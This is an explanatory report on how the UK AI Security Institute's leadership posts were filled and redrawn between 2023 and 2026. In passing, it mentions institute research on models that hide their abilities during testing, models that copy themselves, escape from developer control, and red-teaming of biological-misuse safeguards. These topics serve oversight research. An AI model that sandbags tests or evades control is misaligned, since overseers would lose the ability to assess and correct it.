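Government departments normally have to fill civil-service jobs through fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which enforces this rule, can make exceptions, and AISI asked it for help in 2024. AI companies usually take a recruit from application to first day in about a week, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). DSIT argued that AISI had to work just as urgently and needed skills that the rest of government did not have.

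The Civil Service Commission responded with a trial of "Class Approvals", which let AISI hire a small number of people outside the normal competition if the jobs and the selection process met set conditions, including technical and behavioural interviews. The commission monitored how AISI used the approvals, then expanded the trial and increased the number of exceptions DSIT was allowed. It also publishes the exceptions it approves for jobs at director level and above.

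The director could hire quickly only because an outside regulator allowed it, and DSIT held that permission. The department was also legally responsible for applicants' personal data, according to the AI Safety Institute's *AISI Research Unit Application Privacy Notice* (2024). Hogarth could persuade researchers to apply but could not exempt them from the rules. Leung was more closely involved than Hogarth. She is the only AISI leader the commission quotes, and she says "we devised a process" with its guidance.

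Pay was less flexible. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Senior Software Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* (2024) offered between £65,000 and £135,000 on a contract of 18 to 24 months. At the top of the range, a £66,230 allowance made up almost half the pay. According to The Indian Express, by May 2026 staff below the senior leaders could earn up to £145,000, and some had turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. It is unclear who approved the allowances.

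These pay scales also reversed the usual hierarchy, since the deputy director of talent and operations would earn at most £117,800, less than the best-paid engineers.

### Agreements and advice to ministers

In May 2023, before the institute had a director, Rishi Sunak persuaded the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to let the government test their models before release. A small Downing Street team then had to work out what the promise meant, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025).

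The government first asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which would let someone else run it. The companies refused, and the government dropped the request. It also worried that companies might watch its tests and adjust their models to pass. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests, and the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models. Oliver Ilott, the first director, was working at No. 10 when the talks began, but TIME does not name the officials involved.

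Ministers signed the first agreements with other governments, and the institute's staff put them into practice. Ilott and Leung report in *Our First Year* that AISI had run several joint tests with its American counterpart by November 2024. Some later agreements with companies also covered the whole government. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025) mentions memoranda between the UK government and Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, all with commitments to work with AISI. He describes a research partnership with Google DeepMind as AISI's own, which suggests that the institute had more freedom to arrange joint research.

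The director advised ministers on what the tests meant for policy, a duty AISI listed when it advertised the post in June 2026. However, he reported to the prime minister less directly than Hogarth did. From August 2025 Leung also reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, in her separate role as the prime minister's adviser, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*. The director therefore probably did not have the most access to the prime minister, although he had the most control over the organisation.

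### Oliver Ilott, the founding director

Ilott became director in September 2023. He had been a researcher at the Institute for Government before working on Brexit as a civil servant from 2017 to 2020. He then ran the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team in the first year of the pandemic. His last job before AISI was leading the prime minister's domestic private office, the officials who manage the flow of advice and decisions on home affairs.

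Hogarth lacked this experience. In the taskforce's first report he joked that he was still learning to "speak 'civil service'", and praised Ilott's "General Groves" energy. Leslie Groves was the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, while the physicist Robert Oppenheimer led its main laboratory. The comparison suggests that Ilott would build the organisation and leave the science to researchers. Groves was also Oppenheimer's superior, but Hogarth was mainly praising Ilott's drive, so the comparison is weak evidence of who was in charge.

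The government seems never to have appointed the chief executive it planned in November 2023, so Ilott in effect did the job as director. A year later he and Leung jointly signed the institute's account of its first twelve months, which suggests they already shared the leadership.

Ilott and Leung reported that AISI had tested 16 models, using three main methods. Staff ran automated sets of hundreds of questions to quickly measure a model's abilities. Specialists in particular threats then questioned the model in depth. In "human uplift" studies, which resemble medical trials, AISI measured whether access to AI made people better at potentially harmful tasks. The institute had also begun funding outside research and was helping to coordinate a network of ten similar institutes. Ilott and Leung wrote "we" throughout, so their individual contributions are hard to separate.

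They also welcomed the government's plan to give AISI a legal basis, calling it a critical step towards the "power and independence" the institute needed. Ilott could support the plan in public, but only ministers could put it to Parliament. AISI still had no legal basis when he left.

### Promotion to a post above the institute

Ilott remained responsible for AISI after leaving the directorship. In August 2025 he became interim director general for AI, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence* lists the institute as one of his two responsibilities. The other was AI opportunities, the government's work to get economic and public benefits from AI. From at least that point, AISI's director clearly had a director general above him.

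The job soon grew. In February 2026, DSIT advertised for a permanent director general for emerging technology and AI, with 500 staff and a salary of up to £174,000 a year (Dunton, 2026, *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*). The director general would oversee AISI along with AI regulation, online safety, quantum computing and several other fields. Emran Mian, the permanent secretary, wrote that he was not looking for "the most technical person in the room".

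Ilott had this wider job by June, probably permanently, although London Tech Week's speaker profile, *Ollie Ilot*, lists him as both "Interim Director General" and "Director General". That month he also held an online information session for people interested in becoming AISI's next director. According to the AI Security Institute's job advert, *Director AISI*, applicants who wanted to discuss the job informally had to contact his office.

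Ilott, the founding director, therefore supervised his immediate successor and helped to recruit the next one. This gave AISI a senior official who understood its work, but may have made it harder for Beaumont to change what Ilott had built. It is unclear whether Ilott kept responsibility for AISI after the government broke up DSIT in July.

### Adam Beaumont's appointment

Beaumont's appointment became public in October 2025, when *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reported that he had joined the previous month. AISI confirmed the appointment only after Transformer asked about it.

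He had worked in government since 2007 but, like many intelligence officials, had little public profile. As GCHQ's chief AI officer, he oversaw work to understand AI threats and adopt AI responsibly. According to the AI Security Institute's *Interim Director*, he had also run an AI research laboratory, helped lead the response to major terrorist incidents, and advised on security and defence policy in London and Washington. He therefore knew both the technology and the agencies that used AISI's findings.

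Beaumont told Transformer that he wanted AISI to become "a lasting authority on AI security". He said nobody knew what AI would look like in 10, 20 or 30 years, and that the institute should resist false certainty and gather evidence so that the government could act in proportion to the risks. He returned to GCHQ in August 2026 after less than a year at the institute.

### Did he move AISI towards national security?

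According to Transformer, the appointment appeared to "cement" AISI's focus on national security and would probably strengthen its ties with the intelligence agencies. Writing in MLex, a regulatory news service, Hersey interpreted the appointment as another step towards security and defence and away from the institute's original priority, the safety of AI systems. He said similar institutes around the world were making the same shift.

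Part of this disagreement is about what "safety" and "security" mean. In the institute's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and reducing harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and AI security as protecting AI systems from attack. By those definitions, testing whether a chatbot could help a terrorist make a weapon is safety work, even though it is also a matter of national security. The department included both AI safety and AI security in the institute's remit, and promised that the institute would use the expertise of the defence and national-security community.

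The move towards security also began before Beaumont arrived, so his appointment is consistent with it but cannot have caused it. The head of GCHQ had joined the advisory board two years earlier, and ministers had changed the institute's name seven months earlier.

The research that AISI published under him gives limited support to Hersey's view. Beaumont's review of 2025 includes a test for early signs that models could copy themselves, methods for detecting models that hide their abilities during testing, and a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants. These are safety topics, but he had been in the job for only about three months, so much of the work must have started under Ilott.

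In June 2026 the AI Security Institute's *About* page still listed research on making AI systems behave as intended, keeping control of them if they do not, and limiting their influence on people's views. By then the institute had awarded more than £27 million to over 60 teams through its Alignment Project. Beaumont told the New York Times in May that a major fear was AI's mimicry of human behaviour, a broader concern than cyberattacks or weapons.

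Hersey's argument is stronger on social harms. The founding paper included plans to test for bias and discrimination, but neither was among the examples of research on AISI's website in June 2026. Their absence is weak evidence about Beaumont's own choices, because the list was not complete and ministers had already narrowed the institute's focus when they renamed it.

His effect on relations with the intelligence agencies is harder to judge. He reported several exercises with national-security partners in 2025, but AISI shares much of its research only with selected agencies and companies. AISI already withheld sensitive test results in Ilott's time.

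A director from GCHQ could also face a conflict of interest. The agency both gathers intelligence and protects British networks, so it might want to exploit a weakness in an AI model that AISI would normally ask its developer to fix. There is no public evidence that this happened under Beaumont, who reported that AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 had uncovered dozens of weaknesses in their safeguards against biological misuse.

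## What did the chief technology officer, chief scientist and research directors do?

AISI's technical leaders designed its tests, recruited and trained the people who ran them, and advised officials on what AI might soon be able to do. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer (CTO), had the broadest job. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, increasingly advised other people's teams, and the research directors each led an area of research. Civil servants also led research teams, and their public job descriptions overlap with those of the scientists.

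### The academics who joined in 2023

Research director was the first of these posts, and Yarin Gal was the first to hold it, joining the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023. He ran a machine-learning group at Oxford and kept his associate professorship there, so he presumably worked for the taskforce part-time. The taskforce did not list his duties, but an announcement by his Oxford college, Christ Church, *Professor Yarin Gal appointed Research Director of UK AI taskforce*, mentions "his new team", which suggests he was there to lead researchers as well as advise.

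David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge who worked on deep learning and AI alignment, had the narrower task of helping the taskforce plan its research programme before the Bletchley summit. Computer Weekly called the role "consultative". He stayed for about six months and then returned to academic work and advocacy. His biography at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, calls him a former research director of AISI, but it is probably using the title loosely. The taskforce's September 2023 report, which announced both men, gave that title only to Gal, and Hogarth did not use it for Krueger when he announced his departure in February 2024.

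In October 2023 the taskforce announced that Rumman Chowdhury would be a research director, but this appointment also fell through. She came from Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, and had previously led Twitter's team on the ethics and transparency of machine learning, according to Computer Weekly. By February 2024 she and the institute had agreed to work together in other ways, partly so that she could continue her other projects. AISI therefore lost the recruit whose experience was closest to everyday social harms, the subject that Baroness Harding had complained was missing from the advisory board.

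The taskforce got senior people quickly by hiring academics who kept their university jobs, which also gave AISI a route to younger researchers. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's Red Teaming group, is one of Gal's doctoral students, according to MATS's *Xander Davies*. The Red Teaming group attacks the safeguards on AI models to find weaknesses.

Gal was still working with AISI researchers in 2025. Christ Church, Oxford's *Open-Source AI Safety* (2025) describes a study by researchers from Oxford, AISI and the non-profit EleutherAI, with Gal as senior author. The team filtered potentially harmful knowledge out of the training data for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The resulting models resisted later attempts to put that knowledge back. The study does not show whether Gal was still a research director, and AISI's website did not list him among its leadership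 in November 2026.

### Why did a governance specialist become CTO?

Leung joined the taskforce from OpenAI in October 2023, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced her appointment as CTO in May 2024. Perrigo (2024) writes in *Jade Leung*, a TIME profile, that she left OpenAI to become CTO in October 2023, and the news site BusinessCloud gives the same date. AISI's own account, which treats her arrival and appointment as separate events, is more reliable. Hogarth did not call her CTO when he praised her work in February 2024.

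In most technology companies the CTO is an engineer who decides what to build and how, but Leung's field was AI governance, the study of the rules, standards and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. She had a doctorate in the subject and had co-founded GovAI, a research centre at Oxford. She then worked for OpenAI as a policy adviser and, from June 2022, as its governance lead. According to the AI Summit London's *Jade Leung*, her team there worked on safety standards, international cooperation and approaches to regulation. She had also been a partner at a firm that invested in young technology companies.

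AISI did not explain its choice, but the work suggests a reason. To test whether a model helps criminals hack computers, engineers can write a set of hacking tasks and run the model on them. Someone also has to decide which tasks represent a serious threat, how much help from the model would be worrying, and what ministers or the company could do about a bad result. Those are partly governance questions, and Leung had worked on them before. The publications listed on GovAI's *Jade Leung* page include a paper on regulating frontier AI and another on evaluating models for extreme risks.

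Leung also had the right experience for building an organisation, as she had helped to start a research centre and knew from the inside how an AI company makes decisions about safety. The research directors could supply the expertise in machine learning that she lacked. She therefore had to rely on them for some technical judgements, such as whether a low score showed that a model was harmless or only that the testers had not got it to perform as well as it could.

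According to Perrigo, her main responsibility besides recruiting staff was to design and oversee evaluations of whether models could help people carry out cyber, biological or chemical attacks. AISI was also developing more speculative tests of whether an AI system could escape its designers' control. By September 2024 it had tested two models before their release, one of them Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two months later, Ilott and Leung reported that building the sets of tests had taken thousands of hours and that AISI could now run several testing exercises at once.

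Leung also became AISI's main technical spokesperson. She told TIME in 2024 that AISI was the best single place for a company to have its models tested for a range of serious risks. From August 2025 she split her time between her AISI job and advising the prime minister.

### Geoffrey Irving's path to chief scientist

Irving had a more conventional background for a technical leader, with a doctorate in computer science. He worked on computer graphics at Pixar before moving into AI, where he co-led a team at Google Brain that trained neural networks to prove mathematical theorems. He then led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He is best known for "debate", a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue against each other and a person judges the argument, in the hope that each will expose the other's false claims.

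Irving agreed to join AISI in December 2023 and started in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, a post from October 2024, he recalls asking at a meeting what he would do there if other people were already handling evaluations. Someone asked him what he thought, so he wrote a long list of topics on the whiteboard.

Irving then spent most of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a weak model, the developer may only have to show that the model is not capable of causing severe harm. Once a model is capable enough to cause such harm, the developer has to show that its safeguards work or that the model would not try to cause harm. Irving's job was to work out what safety cases would need at each level of capability.

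This work prepared AISI for the question of what the company or the government should do if a test revealed a serious danger. Its evaluations could not answer that question. Irving told Perrigo in 2024 that the answer might involve gathering strong evidence that technical safeguards worked and recommending how companies should release their models.

The October 2024 post introduces Irving as chief scientist. AISI has since edited the page, at least to add a note about its change of name, but TIME also used the title in January 2025. His work changed gradually along with his title. In his 2026 essay *Reflections on AISI*, he estimates that he at first spent about 80% of his technical advising time on safety cases, a narrow subject, and the other 20% on everything from the statistics of evaluations to how fast AI might progress. By the end, he spent 80% of this time on broad advice to most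 of AISI's research teams, with a focus on catastrophic risks, and 20% on alignment.

The percentages are rough, come from memory and leave out his policy work, but they match what happened to the safety-case team, which AISI set up shortly after he arrived and later split into several teams. Irving says this is because different risks need different kinds of research. Companies already have defences against people who want help with biological weapons, so AISI can try to break those defences. But when AISI began to study how to control AI systems that might act against their developers' wishes, no company had such defences in place, so its researchers had to simulate them, with one group defending and another attacking. As chief scientist, Irving advised on all of this work, so he could hardly spend most of his week on one method.

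In Irving's first few days, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the commitments that AI companies would make at the Seoul summit in May 2024. He travelled to Seoul with the British delegation. At the summit, sixteen companies promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. In 2026, Irving announced that he was leaving to start a non-profit alignment research organisation in California, but would continue to advise AISI.

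### Chris Summerfield and the research director's job

Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, joined as a research director in February 2024 to lead AISI's work on societal impacts. The institute said that researchers, engineers and behavioural scientists would support him. They studied how talking to AI systems affects people, and which tasks people use AI for at work and in private. A neuroscientist suited this research because it measures how people behave as well as what a model can do. He has continued to run his laboratory at Oxford.

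The fullest description of a research director's work is in a later job advert, the AI Security Institute's *Research Director* (2025), published that August. The new director would take over one of three teams (Safeguards, Control, or Cyber and Autonomous Systems) or propose and build a new one. They would set the team's vision, ensure its research was rigorous and change its plans as AI developed.

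Research directors also had duties outside their own teams. According to the advert, they would work with Irving and Leung on the institute's strategy, help decide which research questions mattered most, and train less experienced researchers among a technical staff of 100. They would also deal directly with AI companies, national-security partners and allied governments.

AISI wanted a research director who had led a successful research team in a company or university, typically with at least five years of research in modern machine learning. It usually paid senior technical staff between £105,000 and £145,000 but was willing to pay a research director more. The job required three days a week in London and a stay of at least 12 months. AISI said it might accept people on loan from another employer.

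Research directors faced lighter security requirements than the deputy director of talent and operations, who had to hold clearance for secret material already. They needed only a basic check before starting, although AISI strongly preferred people who could get a higher level of clearance. It invited applicants of any nationality, so someone could come straight from an American AI company if they passed the checks. By November 2026, AISI's website listed Pawan Mudigonda, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Summerfield as its two research directors.

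### Who managed, advised and dealt with companies?

| Post | Managing teams | Advising | Dealing with AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTO | Led the technical staff and oversaw evaluations | Advised the prime minister through a separate post | Spoke publicly for AISI's testing |
| Chief scientist | Worked across most teams | Advised researchers, officials and diplomats | Helped to word the companies' Seoul commitments |
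| Research director | Led one team or area of research | Helped to shape the institute's research agenda | Worked with companies directly |
| Deputy director, Research Unit | Led research teams as a civil servant | Set research strategy, in Burnikell's case | No stated role |

Sources describe overlapping leadership roles at AISI. The AI Summit London's biography of Leung says that she led AISI's technical work and team, and the UK government describes the work of Nate Burnikell, a deputy director and career civil servant, in much the same way. A second deputy director, Konstantin Sietzy, leads a unit that evaluates models and develops ways to reduce their effects on society, according to AIDAQ's *Konstantin Sietzy*, and Summerfield also worked on societal impacts. Sietzy came from the consulting firm McKinsey and had previously run AISI's talent and operations.

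Scientists and officials probably led the same people in different ways. The research director advert covers the team's vision, methods and standards, but not budgets or formal staff appraisals, which are normal duties for a deputy director in the civil service. A researcher might have asked Summerfield whether an experiment was sound and Sietzy whether there was money to run it. It is unclear who decided when the two disagreed, though Leung and the director were the obvious people to do so.

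Contact with companies also took place at several levels. Ministers and senior officials made the main agreements, while Davies's group reported the weaknesses it found to companies. Irving discussed access to models publicly, telling TIME that AISI would ask again for model weights if it needed them. Leung and the research directors also dealt with companies, and none of these accounts names one person in charge of those relationships.

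### Can recruits from AI companies judge them fairly?

Leung came from OpenAI, Mudigonda from Google DeepMind, and Irving from Google DeepMind after earlier working at OpenAI. AISI tests both companies' models. A recruit might still own shares in a former employer, hope to return there, or be reluctant to embarrass old colleagues. Recruits may also bring the company's assumptions and so overlook the same problems as the people they are checking. This is harder to detect because it can happen even when they are honest.

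Critics have mostly focused on AISI's relationship with the companies. According to TIME, officials decided early on that keeping the companies friendly was more important than pressing them for deeper access to their models. TIME added that AISI, without legal powers, could look like a "taxpayer-funded helper" to firms releasing potentially dangerous products. Irving partly agreed, saying that AISI wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies and that this was hard to avoid in a voluntary system.

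Leung's appointment as the prime minister's adviser raised both concerns. It came several weeks after the government signed a partnership with OpenAI, her former employer. The partnership included sharing technical information with AISI. National Technology News' *UK government appoints former OpenAI executive as new AI adviser* reported that campaigners were worried about privacy and the use of public data. They objected to the partnership, not to Leung, and the article does not indicate that she negotiated it. Still, AISI was judging OpenAI's models while working with the company under an agreement meant to bring Britain investment, and AISI's CTO had worked at OpenAI two years earlier.

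The published safeguards are general. DSIT has a policy on conflicts of interest, and the Frontier AI Taskforce promised in 2023 to apply the standard business appointment rules to people who left. Those rules can require former officials to get permission before taking a new job, and can make them wait or limit what they do in it, which helps reduce the risk that officials treat a future employer leniently. It is unclear how the conflicts policy applied to Leung or Irving, including whether either had shares to sell or stayed out of tests on a former employer's models. The government was more specific about Hogarth, whose register lists the companies he had invested in.

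Some of AISI's working methods also make it harder for one person's loyalties to change a result. AISI tested OpenAI's o1 model jointly with its American counterpart, so a second government's researchers saw the evidence. AISI's staff come from universities and intelligence agencies as well as companies. But even the academics have some ties to the industry. Summerfield, for example, had collaborated with DeepMind since its early days as a start-up.

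The test results show little sign of favouritism. By May 2026 AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Google's and Anthropic's, according to The Indian Express. An institute protecting its leaders' former employers would probably have found fewer problems at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But this evidence is limited because AISI often does not publish its results or say whether companies acted on them. If its staff were too lenient, that would be more likely to show in private discussions with companies than in the published findings.

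When Irving left DeepMind, he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy, because he believed that most safety research worth doing needed a company's models and computing power. He now calls that a "bad take" and blames it partly on his "AI lab blinders". Some research does need a company's resources, such as experiments that require full access to the inner workings of the newest models. But Irving thinks people in companies come to see that research as the most important kind because they are best placed to do it. Shared culture and groupthink then narrow the range of ideas further, and independent researchers can try the approaches that companies neglect.

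Irving's argument suggests that someone from an AI company can learn to think differently after leaving, but also that he arrived at AISI with the kind of assumption that critics worry about. He had reasons to stress the value of independent research, as he was about to start an independent organisation and was encouraging people to apply for his old job. But his account is more convincing because he admits a mistake and had doubts about the industry well before he left AISI. In 2024 he wrote that safety research inside companies also speeds up AI progress, and that he had found this uncomfortable.

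AISI could hardly have avoided hiring from the companies, because few other people had worked on the most advanced models. Its dependence on companies voluntarily giving it access is probably a greater threat to its judgement than these hires, since an all-academic staff would face the same pressure to keep companies cooperative. In October 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, AISI still received models before release under voluntary agreements, and Narayan warned against assuming that any such arrangement was permanent.

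## How were the top posts redrawn in 2026?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) lost most of its senior leaders in 2026. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, announced around May that he would leave. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, went back to GCHQ in August, and Jade Leung stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September. Of the five leaders AISI's website had listed with their posts in June, only Ian Hogarth, the chair, and Chris Summerfield, a research director, still had the same jobs in November.

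In June, AISI also tried to change its leadership structure by advertising for a director and a chief research officer (CRO) to run the institute as equals. Henry de Zoete became director in August, but AISI does not appear to have announced a CRO.

### Irving's departure

Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons and moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area. He called AISI his favourite job so far and thought that working inside government had become easier, because officials gave the institute more freedom as it produced results.

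He planned to keep advising AISI, but did not say how many hours he would work or on what subjects. This role could create a conflict of interest because his new non-profit will research alignment, which AISI funds through grants. He would need to stay out of any decision about funding for the non-profit.

Irving ended by inviting experienced people at research-director level to "come and do my job". AISI then advertised a more senior post, that of CRO. Like Irving, the CRO would be a source of scientific judgement, but would also have authority over the research programme, which he does not seem to have had as chief scientist. AISI did not mention the chief scientist in either of its June adverts, so it is unclear whether the CRO would replace Irving or manage his successor.

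The adverts don't mention the CTO either, although Leung still held that post. She and Beaumont already seemed to share some of the management, and the June plan probably made that partnership formal, with a research scientist as the second partner. Leung may already have been thinking of leaving, but the government did not announce her move until September.

### Two equal leaders

In its advert for the director, the AI Security Institute described the director and the chief research officer (CRO) as "equal co-leaders" of about 200 staff, jointly responsible for the institute's strategy, delivery and reputation. The CRO would lead on scientific direction, technical capability and research impact, and the director on policy, national security and operations. *Chief Research Officer*, the institute's advert for the other post, describes the CRO as a co-leader but not explicitly an equal one.

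The CRO would be responsible for the technical vision, choose which research areas to focus on as AI developed, and be personally accountable for AISI's scientific impact. AISI wanted someone with a significant body of original research on frontier AI. The director would set Britain's aims for international cooperation on AI safety, manage relations with the national-security agencies, and oversee AISI's finances, ethics and security. Candidates for director didn't need to know much about AI if they could learn fast, but they needed a record of advising ministers or very senior officials on technically demanding issues.

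| Term | Chief research officer | Director |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | £230,000–240,000 | £100,000–162,500 |
| Expected minimum stay | One year | Three years |
| Nationality | Usual civil-service rules, with a possible alternative route for other nationalities | Usual civil-service rules |
| Security | Baseline checks, plus any vetting the role required | Security Check clearance before appointment |
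| Briefing for candidates | Oliver Ilott, 10 June | Oliver Ilott, 9 June |

The minimum salary offered to the CRO was £67,500 more than the director's maximum, and £56,000 more than the maximum that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had advertised in February for the director general, the official above them both. The CRO's salary was higher because AISI was competing with AI companies for a scientist, not because the CRO was senior to the director.

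Neither expected stay was binding. A one-year term might suit a researcher who wanted a break from a company or university, but it is very short for someone running a research programme. If each CRO left after a year, a director who stayed for three years would work with three CROs.

The nationality rules were also looser for the CRO. Most civil-service jobs are open to British and Irish nationals, Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in Britain, and many Europeans with settled status. That excludes most American researchers. AISI told CRO candidates that it might be able to appoint people of other nationalities by a different route, subject to approval and a visa, but that this could delay their start.

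The security requirements fit the CRO's duties less well. The director needed clearance for secret material before starting, while the CRO advert specified only baseline checks and left open whether further vetting would be needed. But the CRO would advise the national-security community, which would be hard to do for long without seeing secret material.

### What if the co-leaders disagreed?

The division of work would settle some disputes. If the director disliked the design of an experiment, the CRO could overrule the objection, since science was the CRO's responsibility. The director could likewise overrule the CRO on matters such as AISI's security rules.

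However, many decisions would involve both jobs. Suppose a new model did alarmingly well in tests of whether it could escape human control, and the CRO wanted to move researchers from cyber testing to study it. The CRO chose the focus of research, but the director was responsible for the money and for the relationship with the intelligence agencies, which might be waiting for the cyber results. The director could not veto the new research on scientific grounds, but could refuse to break a promise to the agencies or to pay for more staff. Both would be acting within their job descriptions, and the work would stall until one gave way.

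Advice to ministers would be harder to divide, because both leaders had to give it. AISI told candidates for director that they would work with the CRO on this advice, but the CRO was also to advise ministers and the national-security community. If the CRO wanted to warn ministers about a worrying test result at once and the director thought the evidence too weak, ministers might receive two different recommendations. This would prevent either leader from suppressing a result, but it could delay action in an emergency. Both jobs also included relations with AI companies and foreign governments, where the two would face similar problems.

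Neither advert mentions a casting vote or a procedure for settling disputes. Ilott was the obvious person to decide, having overseen AISI as director general and briefed the candidates for both posts. The permanent secretary and ministers were above him. Hogarth could have mediated as chair, but he had no documented power over either leader.

A non-scientist could therefore end up deciding a scientific dispute. The director would probably also have the advantage in a long disagreement, because they would control operations, be expected to stay longer and, at least at first, have better access to secret evidence. The CRO's main leverage would be that they would be hard to replace. If a respected scientist resigned over a disagreement, AISI would find it harder to recruit researchers and to be taken seriously by the companies it tests.

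Splitting the job still made sense, because few leading researchers want to run a government directorate and few experienced officials could design AISI's tests. With two leaders, AISI did not have to find one person who could do both. But the two would be equal only as long as the director general treated them that way.

### De Zoete and Burnikell take over

The government reorganised the level above AISI before filling either post. It broke up DSIT in July, seven weeks after the department issued the candidate packs. On 10 August, Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that Ilott would lead the AI Taskforce in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

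It is unclear whether Ilott still supervises AISI. When the UK government announced the taskforce, it planned to move responsibility for AISI to the same office within the Cabinet Office, which would make it easy for him to oversee both.

De Zoete became AISI's director and Nate Burnikell became its chief strategy officer. Burnikell had been there from the start, as head of safety in the original taskforce and later as deputy director of the Research Unit, although UKTN described both men as joining the organisation.

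Burnikell is a career civil servant. According to the UK government, he joined through an internship for students from poorer backgrounds and then the Fast Stream, the civil service's graduate training scheme. He worked on the Covid-19 response, on supply chains, and on the team that set up Homes for Ukraine, which housed Ukrainian refugees with British hosts.

De Zoete was a special adviser, a minister's political appointee, at the Department for Education from 2010 to 2013. He worked there for Michael Gove and later became digital director of Vote Leave, which campaigned for Britain to leave the European Union (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). In 2018 he co-founded Look After My Bills, a company that moved households to cheaper energy deals, and sold it the following year.

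He also knew AISI well. He advised Rishi Sunak on AI from 2023 to 2024. According to his official biography, *Henry De Zoete*, he led the work that created the institute and the Bletchley Park summit. He was then one of Britain's two lead negotiators for the Seoul summit. The Labour government brought him back in March 2026 as a part-time adviser on investment and AI. DSIT would not tell Trendall whether it had advertised that job or considered anyone else, but said it had followed the recruitment rules.

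The director's post, by contrast, was publicly advertised, and the timing suggests that de Zoete got it through that competition. His record matched much of what AISI wanted, especially in advising ministers and negotiating with other governments. But unlike Beaumont's, his official biography lists no intelligence or defence post, and the companies he had run were very different from a government research institute.

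De Zoete has also invested in more than a hundred start-ups. As a civil servant, he must declare interests that could affect his work, but it is unclear whether he owns shares in companies that AISI tests or hires, or whether he sold any when he became director. The government eventually published such details for Hogarth.

Within weeks, de Zoete had to defend AISI's access to new models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, he wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, but he said the company had given no organisation outside the United States access to it. ITPro also cited a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share their next models with AISI until American officials had tested them.

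Under the June plan, the director would secure the companies' cooperation, and the CRO would also represent the government in talks with them. A well-known scientist as CRO might have helped de Zoete deal with the companies' researchers. But if Politico was right, the decision was the American government's to make, and a CRO's contacts in the companies would probably have made little difference.

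### Leung becomes vice-chair

On 23 September the Cabinet Office announced that Leung would step down as AISI's CTO and the prime minister's adviser on AI at the end of the month "due to personal circumstances". She would become AISI's vice-chair, security advisor to the AI Taskforce, and a part-time visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University.

Moving from CTO to vice-chair changed her power over AISI more than her new title suggests. She led the technical staff and oversaw evaluations as CTO, whereas her new role is to "provide strategic advice", and the announcement gives her no authority over staff or money. It also leaves out her hours, pay and length of term. Hogarth, the chair, had no documented power to instruct civil servants, so she probably has none either.

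She could still have considerable influence. The leaders of the research teams were likely to listen to her because she had helped to build those teams, and her post with the AI Taskforce let her bring AISI's findings to the people who direct the government's AI strategy. AISI could draw on her knowledge after she gave up full-time work, but it no longer had its most senior technical manager.

### Who replaced Irving, Leung and the missing CRO?

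It is unclear who, if anyone, took over from Irving or Leung. The Cabinet Office promised a new adviser to the prime minister "in due course" but did not mention a new CTO.

A copy of the AI Security Institute's own job board from 12 October lists eight openings. One invites expressions of interest from possible research directors. Irving had asked candidates at that level to take over his job, so AISI may have planned to divide his work among research directors instead of appointing another chief scientist. None of the eight openings is for a CRO, CTO or chief scientist, but this is only weak evidence that AISI had stopped looking, because it had advertised the CRO's job on a public-sector recruitment site and could have been considering candidates privately.

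Several things could explain why AISI appears to have no CRO. It may not have found a suitable scientist, since even £240,000 is far below what AI companies pay their best researchers. A foreign candidate could have been waiting for approval or a visa. The break-up of DSIT could have delayed the appointment, or the new government could have dropped the idea.

Burnikell's promotion to chief strategy officer, a post that was not in the June plan, may be a sign that the CRO post was dropped. He had already led AISI's technical teams as a deputy director, so he could take on the CRO's management work, but not the role of a leading scientist with original research to his name. If he did take on that work, AISI would have relied more on Summerfield and the other research director, Pawan Mudigonda, for scientific judgement. The government has not described the chief strategy officer's duties, so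 this is a guess.

AISI added to the uncertainty in November, when it called de Zoete and Burnikell its "Directors" in a letter to Burnham without explaining the plural. Their official biographies give only de Zoete that title, and Byrne had addressed only him as director in September. The most likely explanation is that both men hold the civil-service grade of director. Burnikell had been a deputy director, one grade below, so an ordinary promotion would have raised him to that grade.

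Alternatively, the two may now lead AISI together, in a version of the partnership it advertised in June. A civil servant who had managed researchers would then hold the role that AISI had intended for a scientist.

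## Who set the research direction?

Nobody had sole charge of AISI's research, even before it advertised for a chief research officer. Ministers decided which kinds of risk it should work on, and occasionally added or removed a subject. The scientists seem to have chosen most of the questions and methods, while senior civil servants set up the teams and budgets to carry them out. AI companies and, in autumn 2026, the American government affected which models AISI could study.

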